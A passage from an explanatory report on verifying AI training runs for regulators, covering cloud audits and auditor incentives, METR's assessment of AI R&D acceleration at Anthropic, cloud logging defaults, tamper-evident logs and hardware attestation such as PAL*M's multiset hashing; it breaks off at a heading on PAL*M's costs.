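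The guidelines for model providers direct auditors to obtain existing SOC 2 and ISO reports and confirm that they cover the training environment. This avoids duplicate work, and the scope check guards against relying on a report that leaves out a relevant building. But one auditor may then rely on another's tests without anyone having repeated them. If the Frankfurt host's auditor missed the engineer's session, the developer's auditor would probably miss it too.

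A clean report on the host also leaves out much of what the tenant does. SOC 2 reports list controls that tenants must operate themselves, such as choosing who can open their storage. If the Frankfurt firm gave a contractor in another country a password to the patient files, the host could have followed all its procedures and still received a clean report.

A regulator that wants a finding about one run needs a different kind of engagement. Accountants can already examine a specific statement, such as "between 1 and 30 June, every job on this account ran on machines in Frankfurt". They can also carry out a fixed list of procedures and report the results without giving an overall opinion. A regulator could write that list. It could have the accountants match the machine serial numbers in the job records to the machines in the building, read every administrator session, total the chip-hours,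 and compare the hash of the last checkpoint with the hash of the model that the firm released. All hosts would then face the same tests, and the regulator could compare the results. The audit would be vendor-neutral in that the regulator chooses its contents, although the evidence would still come largely from vendors' records.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The closest AI case to a finding of this kind is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, examined confidential records inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and published a conclusion about a disputed fact, namely how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. A regulator might want an auditor to do the same for a training run, although METR's assessment was not an accountant's audit and did not check where Anthropic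 trained its models.

METR worked with Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The data included test scores for unreleased models, figures on training computation, headcounts, spending on AI agents and staff surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, within an agreed scope that excluded particularly sensitive subjects, according to passages from the report in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

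METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. An index combining scores on many tests was one important piece of evidence. It had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research, though with significant uncertainty. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

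An outsider could hardly have reached that last conclusion. To rule out computation as the cause, METR had to know how much computation Anthropic had used for training, including for models that nobody outside the company could buy or test. Companies rarely publish such figures. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites computing and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material that the company cannot share with the public. A regulator checking how much computation was used to train a model would want the same figures.

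Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing information. METR reported that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. It also redacted the detailed description of the data METR had seen, so the public version contains only a summary.

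METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, according to Head Topics' *Why a new report on Anthropic automating AI development is alarming researchers*. METR described most of the redacted information as "very high-level", but took no position on whether commercial reasons justified removing it. It also acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can't see the evidence, so they can't argue for a different interpretation. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions but accepted that they make METR's work harder to check.

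In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models and gave METR a private version. METR's comparison of the two is the clearest example of why access is useful. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public wording is literally true of 1.97, but a reader would probably imagine a lower number.

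The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold. KSL reports METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. Nobody could have established this from the public report alone. If the Frankfurt firm wrote one account of its run for the regulator and a franker one for its board, an auditor with access to both could find the same sort of gap.

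An evaluator can also find fault with a company's reasoning without finding a false figure. METR (2026) had found in May that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. For example, METR considered a staff survey about the use of the model weak evidence because of its sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. A regulator that only checked whether Anthropic had conducted the survey would have missed these weaknesses.

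METR depended heavily on Anthropic's cooperation. Two Anthropic researchers spent substantial time collecting data and doing analysis for the assessment, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information it considered too sensitive. After a pilot review in 2025, METR acknowledged that its practices at the time would not stand up to a developer that tried to game the review. There is no sign that Anthropic did so, and it broadly accepts the findings. But a regulator needs methods that also work on companies that are hiding something.

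The redactions have since led to a dispute with the British Parliament. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's operations in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that a good reason to keep material from the public does not justify withholding it from a committee that can receive it in confidence.

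Byrne's distinction also makes sense for training audits. The public does not need to see the Frankfurt firm's training settings or the names of its hospitals, but a regulator that receives only the auditor's conclusion is trusting the auditor instead of the vendor. It should at least be able to see the evidence behind the conclusion and ask a second expert to examine it.

### Proposals for levels of access and assurance

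Three weeks before the assessment appeared, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR much wider access under a separate programme. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited categories of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture.

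Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three levels. Outside organisations at the lowest level carry out narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator at the highest level. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. The two arrangements are similar in the desks and laptops they provide, but bank examiners work for the state, and a bank cannot end the arrangement when it dislikes their findings.

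An outside auditor who asks for the job logs receives whatever the company exports, while an auditor with an employee's account and a desk at the developer can open the scheduler, notice a job that nobody mentioned and ask a nearby engineer about it. In a hosted pipeline, though, an auditor at the developer could not see what the host's administrators do. A regulator would need auditors at both companies, or one auditor with access to both.

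*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes grading audits on four "AI Assurance Levels", which range from audits of limited duration to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. A shared scale like this would help a regulator understand what "audited" means in a given case. For the Frankfurt firm, a low level might mean a week of interviews and document review. At a high level, auditors would have to assume that the firm and the host might both lie, and would need evidence neither could have fabricated.

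Giving auditors deeper access makes confidentiality harder to protect. At a May 2026 workshop on verification, OpenMined presented a way for auditors to test a model without receiving it or revealing their tests to the developer, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). Such methods depend partly on confidential computing. They suit questions that can be written as a program, but would not help an auditor find out, for example, why an engineer logged in on a Sunday.

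Any scheme also needs a way to determine who is competent to audit. SOC 2 auditors need an accounting licence, and national accreditation bodies check the organisations that issue ISO certificates. Anthropic has set its own requirements for its evaluators, who need expertise in assessing advanced models, including how tests can go wrong, and should hold no equity in the company. These requirements are reasonable, but if a developer also decides who meets them, it is in effect choosing its own auditors.

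According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, Byrne's parliamentary committee heard that independent evaluators lack guaranteed access to companies. The committee's report recommends a new regulator with the legal power to require independent verification of safety claims, so developers would no longer decide whether to allow it. The proposal covers AI safety in general, but the regulator could plausibly use this power to verify claims about training.

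### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In an ordinary cloud audit, the host chooses the auditor, negotiates the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm next year. An auditor who finds too much may lose the client to a more lenient competitor. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines address independence, but one of their tests is whether the assessment's independence is overseen by the host's senior management, who have the most to lose from a bad result.

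Auditors also have reasons to be honest. They can lose their licences, customers who relied on a bad report may sue them, and a reputation for worthless reports can lose them business. How well this protects customers depends on whether anyone discovers the bad audits, which can take years in technology. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites and told the public that it rechecked every holder annually, but visitors could not tell from a seal whether it had done so. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of these checks between 2006 and 2013. The company settled for $200,000.

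The best evidence on whether a different payment system helps comes from Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report the readings to the environmental regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative over two years. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups of about equal size. Plants in one group continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

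For the other group, the researchers changed several things at once. They assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, so that no plant could reward a favourable report. Independent technicians repeated some of the measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings proved accurate.

Under the old system, many auditors reported figures just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while the technicians' measurements put the true share at about 59%. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants responded by cutting emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations. Some auditing firms worked in both groups and were more truthful under the new rules, so the improvement did not come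 only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

A regulator could copy much of this for cloud audits. Hosts could pay into a fund in proportion to the number of AI chips they operate, and the regulator could draw an auditor for each host from an approved list. A second auditor could then repeat a random share of the tests. If the regulator rechecked one audit in five, an auditor who falsified ten reports would have a 0.8^10, or about 11%, chance of escaping every recheck. This assumes a recheck always exposes a false report, which is optimistic, but even a less reliable recheck would give auditors a reason to be careful.

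Random assignment would be harder to copy, because few firms have staff who understand both cloud security and large training runs, whereas Gujarat had many firms that could measure smoke. Some of those few also sell consulting services to the hosts, so a random draw could select an auditor that hopes to win the host as a client. The regulator would have to exclude firms with recent or pending business with the host, which could leave very few. If only two remained, each host could guess its next auditor fairly well.

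Evaluators can also depend on AI companies for access, not only for money. METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, but KSL reports that AI companies have given it access and tokens, meaning free use of their models. A developer that disliked a report could refuse access the next time. Central payment would not prevent this, so the evaluator would need a right of access that the company cannot withdraw.

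In the factory experiment, a technician could also return within weeks and measure a chimney again without relying on the plant's records, because the chimney was still smoking. The Frankfurt run, by contrast, ends after 30 days and the host then assigns the chips to other customers, so a second auditor could repeat the first one's tests only on the surviving records. If the host had altered those records before the first audit, both auditors would reach the same wrong answer, and the regulator would take their agreement as confirmation.

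The researchers in Gujarat could also compare each reading with a numerical legal limit. Many cloud criteria require judgement, such as whether a control is "adequate", and honest auditors may disagree. Rechecks would work better for narrow questions with a definite answer: how many sessions the host recorded, how many of them came from outside the EU, and whether the chip-hours match the bill. The Gujarat researchers changed assignment, payment and rechecking together, so their results do not show how much each contributed. A regulator that adopted only the cheapest part should not expect the full 80% improvement.

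## Standardised logs of jobs and data access

If a host alters its records before the first audit, a second auditor will find nothing wrong with them. A regulator can reduce this risk by having the host log a training run as it happens, in a form that reveals later changes. A log is a file in which software records each event, such as the start of a job or the opening of a file. The large cloud providers already offer such logs to their tenants, who mostly use them to investigate break-ins and faults.

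### What a cloud records about a training job

On 1 June, an engineer at the Frankfurt firm asks the host for 1,000 H100 chips. The host's software checks the engineer's credentials and logs the account name, the time, the region, the request's network address, and the number and type of machines. H100s usually come eight to a machine, so the firm gets 125 machines. Further entries record when each machine starts and stops.

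The storage service can keep a second log, recording the file name, time and account each time a machine requests a file or part of one. Suppose the firm's tokenised text fills 10 terabytes in 400 files. The log would have 50,000 entries if each of the 125 machines loads every file, or about 1.25 million if the machines together stream the text once in 8-megabyte pieces. An ordinary computer can search either log in minutes.

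Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* says the logs record "who did what, where, and when", but a regulator should be careful with each of these. "Who" is an account, which several people may share. "Where" is a label the host gives to a group of data centres. The host's software copies this label into each entry without measuring anything, so if the host mislabelled a building, every entry from that building would be wrong in the same way.

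The "what" in a log entry is usually a file name. If someone swapped a file for another with the same name before the job started, the entry for the read would look the same. To know what the job read, the regulator also needs a hash of the contents to compare with the hashes the firm committed to on the first day.

### What the logs miss

The storage service writes a log entry only when it delivers a file. If a job copies its whole dataset to the machines at the start, as it does by default on Amazon's training service, the log would show a burst of reads on the first day and then almost nothing. A regulator could not tell from the log whether another program on the same machines later opened the local copies. Many clusters instead use a shared file system, which programs access like a local disk and which usually doesn't log individual reads.

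The logs can also miss copies made before the run. If a contractor downloaded the hospitals' files on 20 May and the firm turned on data logging on 1 June, the log would not show the download. A job in a different account could then train on the contractor's copy under new file names, and nothing in the firm's logs would connect that job to the hospitals.

The host's own staff are even harder to track. A tenant's logs mainly cover requests made through the host's customer interface, which an administrator who controls the underlying machines may not need. Google Cloud's separate Access Transparency log records its employees' actions when they access a customer's content. A privacy regulator asking about an engineer abroad would get closest to an answer from this log, but Google is reporting on its own employees.

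Even an entry about a known request may not show where the request came from. When one service calls another over Google's internal network, including at a user's request, the log gives the caller's address only as "private". A regulator could not tell from that field whether a read began outside the EU.

### Default settings at three large clouds

The Frankfurt firm has a log of file reads only if it turned that logging on. AWS's *Logging data events* explains that CloudTrail, Amazon's logging service, omits "data events", which include reading a stored file, unless the customer enables them and pays extra. According to AWS's *WKLD.07*, the default entries cover creating, modifying and deleting resources. Google's default is similar, and Google explains that logs of data access can become very large.

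Microsoft's *Troubleshoot with storage resource logs* explains that Azure customers choose which storage operations to log and where to send the entries. Azure keeps no storage logs by default, according to *4.13 Ensure Storage logging is Enabled for Blob Service*, a checklist for Azure customers from the security company Tenable.

| Cloud | Recorded by default | Off until the tenant turns it on |
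|---|---|---|
| AWS | Creating, changing and deleting resources | Reads and writes of individual files |
| Google Cloud | Changes to resources and settings, which tenants cannot stop recording; requests refused under a security policy | Reads and writes of the tenant's data, except in the BigQuery database service |
| Microsoft Azure | Creating, changing and deleting resources | Reads, writes and deletions of stored files |

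A firm that kept the default settings on any of the three would have a good record of renting 1,000 chips, but no record of which files those chips read. A regulator could close much of this gap by requiring tenants to turn on data logging before a run begins, since nobody can create the missing entries afterwards.

The regulator would also need to see the logging settings. AWS lets customers save money by filtering data events, for example to log only certain operations. A firm could log every read of the approved folder and none of a second folder, and its log would look complete. Google Cloud keeps the settings for data logging in the access permissions, and it records changes to permissions in a log that tenants cannot turn off. If someone stopped data logging on 12 June and restarted it on 14 June, both changes should appear in that log.

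Some gaps have innocent causes. An older edition of the Azure checklist, Tenable's *3.13 Ensure Storage logging is Enabled for Blob Service*, warns that Azure logs storage requests on a "best-effort basis", so an honest firm's log could lack some entries. Google writes no audit entries for access to files that a tenant has made public. If the firm made the patient records public, the log would contain the change of permissions but none of the downloads that followed.

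The three companies also describe the same event differently. Amazon logs a file read as "GetObject", Google as "storage.objects.get" and Microsoft as "GetBlob", and the surrounding fields differ too. A program could translate between these formats fairly easily, but it could not supply information that only some of the clouds record.

### How a log becomes tamper-evident

An administrator can edit an ordinary log file. The host can use hashes to ensure that other people would notice an edit.

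The simplest method is a hash chain. The software hashes each log entry together with the previous hash, so each hash depends on that entry and all earlier ones. Suppose the host sends the regulator the latest hash every evening. If the host later deletes the entry for an administrator's session on 14 June, the hashes from that point on will no longer match those the regulator received.

CloudTrail offers a version of this, in which Amazon signs an hourly summary of the log files and links it to the previous one. This protects a regulator against a tenant that edits its own logs, but less so against Amazon, which holds the signing key.

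A hash chain is slow to check. To confirm that one entry belongs to the chain, the regulator has to recompute every hash from that entry to the latest one, which requires all the later entries. In a host's log, most of those would concern other tenants.

A Merkle tree solves this problem. For a log with eight entries, A to H, the software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs to get AB, CD, EF and GH. It hashes those in pairs to get ABCD and EFGH, then hashes these two together to get a single hash called the root, which changes if any entry changes.

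If the regulator has the root and wants to check entry C, the host sends it C and the hashes of D, AB and EFGH. These three hashes are called an inclusion proof. The regulator hashes C and combines the result with D to get CD, combines CD with AB to get ABCD, and combines ABCD with EFGH. If the final result equals the root, C is in the log. The regulator learns nothing about the other seven entries except these hashes.

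Each additional hash in the proof doubles the number of entries the tree can hold, so a proof for a log with n entries needs about log₂(n) hashes. Since 2^30 is about 1.07 billion, a proof for a log of one billion entries needs about 30. With a common 32-byte hash, the whole proof takes up 30 × 32 = 960 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of text.

The regulator also has to know that the host did not rewrite old entries while adding new ones. Suppose the log had six entries on Monday and eight on Tuesday, and the regulator kept both roots. The host sends the regulator the hashes of ABCD, EF and GH, which form a consistency proof. The regulator first combines ABCD with EF, which should give Monday's root. It then combines EF with GH, and combines ABCD with the result, which should give Tuesday's root. If both match, Tuesday's log begins with the same six entries as Monday's.

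A dishonest host could still keep two logs and show one to the regulator and the other to the hospitals. Each log would be consistent with its own past, so neither the regulator nor the hospitals would notice unless they compared roots. To prevent this, the host can send every new root to outside witnesses, such as a university, a hospital association and a rival cloud company. A witness checks the consistency proof and signs the root only if it extends the last root the witness signed.

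If the regulator and the hospitals accept only roots signed by three of five witnesses, the host would need six signatures for two conflicting logs, so at least one witness would have to sign both. An honest witness would refuse to do so. The witnesses see only hashes, so the host does not have to show them patient data or customer names.

The host can also edit an entry before sending out the root that covers it. With daily roots, it would have up to a day to remove a session it wanted to hide. Sending a root every minute would cut that to a minute and add very little data, since each root is only 32 bytes.

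### Events that nobody logged

Each of these checks starts from a log entry, so the host could pass them all even if data logging was off when an engineer copied the hospitals' files. Regulators have several partial remedies for unlogged events.

One safeguard is to number the entries. If the software on each machine numbers its events in order and the regulator finds 4,811 followed by 4,813, an entry is missing. This exposes a deletion between the machine and the log, including one made before the next root. The machine should also write an entry every minute, even if nothing has happened, so that switching off the logging software leaves a gap in the timestamps. But a host that controls the software could make it ignore certain events, so that they never receive a number.

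Another remedy is for a different party to keep a second log. Google writes its data access logs to the project that owns the data. If the hospitals kept the files in their own project and let the firm's job read them there, each read would appear in a log that the hospitals control, provided they had turned on data access logging.

In the example, the hospitals should find 50,000 reads, because 125 machines each loaded 400 files. If they find 50,400, somebody may have taken one extra copy of the whole dataset. The extra reads could also be innocent: if one machine broke down, its replacement would have loaded all 400 files too. The regulator could check the host's job log for a replacement machine on that date.

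The hospitals' log and the firm's log would still both come from Google's software, so an error or a lie at Google could affect both. The hospitals would have more independent evidence if they encrypted each file and kept the keys on their own server. Anyone opening a file would then have to request the key from that server, and the hospitals would log the request outside Google's control. Their log would not show what happened to the file after somebody decrypted it.

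Billing records are a third source, written by the host rather than the tenant. Clouds commonly charge for data that leaves a region. If the firm's log contains no transfers out of Frankfurt but its invoice includes a charge for 10 terabytes sent elsewhere, the firm needs to explain the discrepancy. Comparing billed chip-hours with the job log could also reveal a missing job. Billing records don't reveal what the host's own administrators do, because the host doesn't bill them.

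A stronger approach is to make the action depend on the log. Several major web browsers do this with the certificates that identify websites. They reject a certificate unless it comes with evidence that a public log has accepted it, so an unlogged certificate is of little use to an attacker.

The hospitals could similarly have their key server release keys only to jobs already in the log. The firm then could not decrypt the files in an unlogged job, although it could still misuse a copy it had decrypted earlier. To enforce the rule against the host's own administrators, the hospitals would also need hardware-signed measurements of the software on the machines.

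VeritasChain Standards Organization, which publishes an open log format for AI decisions, advertises "completeness guarantees" that would let a company prove its system did not generate a particular piece of content. The format's hash chains, Merkle trees and outside logs can show that nobody removed a request after the software recorded it, but a company could still run a second copy of the system without the logging software.

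### Standards for AI logs

ISO/IEC 24970, the main international standard for AI logging, was still unfinished in the summer of 2026. It had just reached the final draft stage in June, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), a fact sheet from Luxembourg, still listed it as under development in July.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft that national standards bodies voted on, is mostly about AI systems in operation. It lists events that should trigger a log entry, including software errors, unusual inputs, user requests, suspected attacks and gradual changes in the model's behaviour. One clause covers logging the development of a machine-learning model so that auditors can examine it. The draft therefore touches on training, but it defines auditability in terms of the "operation and use" of a system.

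The draft lets companies select which events to log according to their own assessment of risk, but they must explain their criteria in the technical documentation. They also decide what protection the log needs against tampering. Two developers could both comply while one logs every file a training job reads and the other logs none, so a regulator could not rely on the standard to make their records comparable.

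The European standards body CEN is writing a companion standard, prEN 18229-1, to support the EU's AI Act. Smith explains that the international standard supplies the technical basis and the European one connects it to the law. Once the Commission formally recognises such a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The public consultation on the draft ended on 20 August 2026, and CEN lists May 2027 as the publication date.

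Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, in its May 2026 draft, interprets this as being able to reconstruct how a system was functioning. An authority should be able to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. These checks concern the finished product, so a log could fully support them without recording anything about the chips or files used in training.

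The draft requires providers of systems that could cause irreversible harm to keep logs long enough to identify the harm and trace its cause. A similar rule for training would be valuable, because a privacy complaint about the hospitals' records might arrive years after the run, when the host has routinely deleted its log entries.

Article 12 does not yet apply in practice because the EU postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026). The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

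If the Frankfurt firm turned its model into a stand-alone system for deciding which emergency patients to treat first, the system would be high-risk under the Act and the December 2027 date would apply. If the model became part of a medical device that needs outside approval, the later date would probably apply. If the firm only released the language model for others to build on, Article 12 would not apply to it, because the article covers high-risk systems and not general-purpose models.

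### Standards for signed statements and models

Software engineers have made more progress with formats for signed statements. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has published a design called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) for recording such statements in transparency logs. The design, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), describes how a company signs a statement about a product and registers it with a "transparency service". The service adds the statement to an append-only log and returns a receipt, which anyone can use to check that the log contains the statement.

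The Frankfurt firm could use SCITT to register the statement "this model came from job 7 on 30 June", and the host could register its own statement about the same job. The regulator could then show that each company had made its statement by a certain date and had not changed it since. SCITT is not specific to AI, and it does not specify what a statement about training should contain. *SCITT Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), which describes the standard way for programs to communicate with a transparency service, was still a draft in May 2026.

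The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in 2025. The tool hashes every file in a model and signs the list of hashes, so that anyone who downloads the model can check that it is the one the developer signed. It covers only the finished files, not training or operation, but it can still help a regulator link a training run to a model. If the host logs the hash of the last file the job wrote, the regulator can look for the same hash in the signed list.

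This link breaks easily, because any change to the weights changes the hash. One more hour of training is enough, and so is compressing the model by storing its weights with fewer digits, as many developers do before release. The regulator would then need a signed statement for each step from the checkpoint to the released model, giving the hashes of the input and output files.

Provenance formats can record the steps in a training job. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) records which system built a piece of software, which inputs it used, and when the build started and finished. A training job fits this pattern fairly well, with the data and code as inputs and the weights as the output. CycloneDX and SPDX, two formats for listing a product's components, now include fields for AI models and their training data. However, none of the three was designed to show a regulator where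 training took place or who had access to the data.

A provenance record is only the firm's own declaration if the firm fills in the list of inputs. The firm would find the record harder to falsify if the host's training service filled in the list automatically. But SLSA requires only a "best effort" at listing every input, even at a level designed to stop a customer from tampering with the record. A job could therefore read an unlisted folder of patient files and still receive a valid, signed provenance record.

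## Hardware attestation of code and training data

A provenance record can leave out a folder of patient files because the firm or the host controls the software that writes the record. Hardware attestation moves part of the recording to the processor, which hashes the software that a machine loads and signs the hash with a key that neither the firm nor the host can read. Researchers have extended this to the data a training job reads and the model it produces, but so far only for jobs on a single GPU, the type of chip used for most AI training.

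### How remote attestation works

Suppose a machine in Frankfurt requests the key to the patient files from the hospitals' key server. The server must check whether that machine is running the training program the hospitals approved.

The server first sends a challenge, a random number that the machine has to include in its answer. This stops anyone from replaying an answer the machine gave last week, when it may have been running different software.

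The machine's response contains measurements, which are hashes of each piece of software. When the machine powers on, permanent code in the chip hashes the program that starts the operating system. That program hashes the core of the operating system, which can then hash the training program. The chip keeps the results in a register that software can add to but not rewrite, so a malicious program cannot erase the evidence that it was loaded.

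The processor then signs the measurements and the random number. Each chip has its own signing key, and a certificate from the manufacturer shows that the key belongs to a genuine chip. The server checks the certificate, the signature and the random number, and compares the measurements with reference values, which are the hashes of the software it expects. If somebody had changed one line of the training program, its hash would not match and the server would refuse to release the key it holds.

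*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out RATS (Remote Attestation Procedures), the IETF's vocabulary for these exchanges. One of its examples is a healthcare system that withholds patient records from a computer in an unknown state. The table applies the RATS roles to the Frankfurt run.

| Role | Who could fill it | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Each machine with its GPUs | Signed evidence about its software |
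| Endorser | Intel and NVIDIA | Certificates showing that the chips' keys are genuine |
| Reference value provider | Intel and NVIDIA for their firmware, the hospitals for their data | The hashes to expect |
| Verifier | A laboratory appointed by the regulator, or a chip maker's online service | A check of the evidence |
| Relying party | The regulator, or the hospitals' key server | A decision based on the verifier's result |

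The firm could collect a result from a verifier and show it to the regulator later. It could also send the regulator the signed evidence, which the regulator would pass to a verifier of its choice. The evidence would be more useful to a regulator investigating a complaint two years after the run, because a second verifier could check the first one's work.

### Attesting a processor and a GPU together

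Cloud hosts usually divide a computer into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. The program that manages them, the hypervisor, can normally read their memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory with keys that the hypervisor never has, as *C8s* (2026) explains. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

This protection would be of little use for training if it covered only the processor, because the data and weights spend most of the run in GPU memory. NVIDIA has therefore added a confidential mode to its H100 and later GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, its Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100, each hold a signing key that the company fuses into the chip during manufacture and that no software can read. The GPU still relies on the confidential virtual machine, which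 checks whether the GPU is trustworthy and then sends it data over an encrypted link (Intel, 2026).

To attest both together, software in the virtual machine collects evidence from the processor and, through NVIDIA's driver, from each GPU. Intel's online service checks the processor's evidence and forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service, which compares it with NVIDIA's reference values. Intel's service then returns one signed token with both results. A request can cover up to eight GPUs, so the Frankfurt run would need at least 125 tokens, one for each machine. The regulator would still need other evidence that the 125 machines had worked on the same job.

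Confidential computing can help establish who read the hospitals' files. An engineer at the host who logs in from another continent would see only encrypted memory. Encryption would not stop the training program from sending the files to another server, however. Someone therefore has to review the program's source code and confirm that the approved hash belongs to a program built from that code.

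The measurements also have to cover everything that affects the program's behaviour. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) cites a security audit of WhatsApp's confidential AI system, which found that gaps in the measurements were a major source of weaknesses. For example, a setting that changes what the program does may lie outside the files that the machine hashes. *EnclaveX* (2026) proposes a partial remedy, in which a component of the operating system measures the AI program inside the virtual machine and the program receives secret keys only if it passes.

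Routine software updates complicate attestation further. The software on the Swiss system changed while Apertus was being trained, and under attestation each new software combination would have needed its own reference values. A regulator that was slow to approve a patch could halt an honest developer's training run.

### Linking a model to its training data

The evidence described so far identifies software, but a regulator also wants to know which data went into which model. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, January 2026) describes a system that attests how an operation's inputs and outputs are related, for example that a certain model came from training a certain design on a certain dataset.

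With PAL\*M, a training job runs inside a confidential virtual machine. PAL\*M hashes the dataset, the model's architecture, the training settings and the tokenizer (the program that turns text into tokens) as the job uses them, and hashes the model when it is finished. It places these hashes in the part of the processor's report that Intel leaves open for a program's own data, along with the name of the operation and a challenge. Since the regulator is usually not online when a job starts, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest basing the challenge on a timestamp.

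The processor adds its own measurement of the virtual machine, and a separate Intel component signs the report. The regulator can check the signed report without receiving the patient records or the weights.

The measurement of the virtual machine makes the other hashes credible. The Frankfurt firm could write a program that trains on one folder and reports the hash of another, but that program would have a different measurement. The regulator would notice the difference if it knew the correct program's measurement.

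Attestations can also form the chain of signed statements a regulator needs to follow a model through later changes to its weights. The firm could attest to converting the hospitals' records into tokens, then to training the model, then to compressing the finished model before release. The output hash of each step should match an input hash of the next.

### Why the order of the records matters

A large dataset does not fit into the virtual machine's protected memory, so most of it stays on a disk that the host controls. If the program hashed the whole dataset on the first day and read it over the following month, someone could swap files in between. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as the job reads it.

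Training programs usually read records in random order, which makes a hash chain unsuitable for combining these hashes. A chain gives one result for records read in the order A, B, C and another for B, C, A. Two honest runs on the same data would end with different hashes, and the regulator could not check either against a value the hospitals had calculated beforehand.

PAL\*M uses a multiset hash, which gives the same result in any order. It turns each record into a number, multiplies the numbers together and keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime number:

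MSH = h(record 1) × h(record 2) × … × h(record n) mod q

Here h is the function that turns a record into a number, q is the prime, and "mod q" means the remainder after dividing by q. Suppose q is 101 and three records have the hashes 7, 12 and 30. Their product is 2,520, which is 24 × 101 + 96, so the result is 96. If the job reads them in the order 30, 7, 12, the first product is 210, which leaves a remainder of 8, and 8 × 12 is again 96.

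If somebody alters the third record so that its hash becomes 31, the product is 2,604 and the result is 79. Reading the first record twice changes the result to 66. The program stores only the latest remainder, so it needs no more memory for a billion records than for three.

With a prime as small as 101, a wrong dataset would give the right answer about once in a hundred tries. The PAL\*M prototype uses a prime of 2,048 bits, which has more than 600 digits, so an accidental match is practically impossible.

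Ignoring the order creates a loophole, because the order of the records can affect the finished model. A dishonest host could deliver record 9 when the program requests record 5, and record 5 when it requests record 9. The swap would not change the product of the record hashes. PAL\*M prevents this by hashing each record together with the number that the program requested. Record 9's text has a different hash at position 5 than at position 9, so the final result no longer matches.

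The method assumes that the job reads every record exactly once. A job that crashes and resumes from a checkpoint may read some records again, which would change the product even though nobody had cheated. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree for jobs that use only part of a dataset, though this adds work for each record.

The hospitals would probably have an ordinary hash of their files, not a multiset hash. PAL\*M can read the dataset once and attest that both hashes match it. The firm could then use the multiset hash for every later run on the same data.

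### What PAL\*M costs

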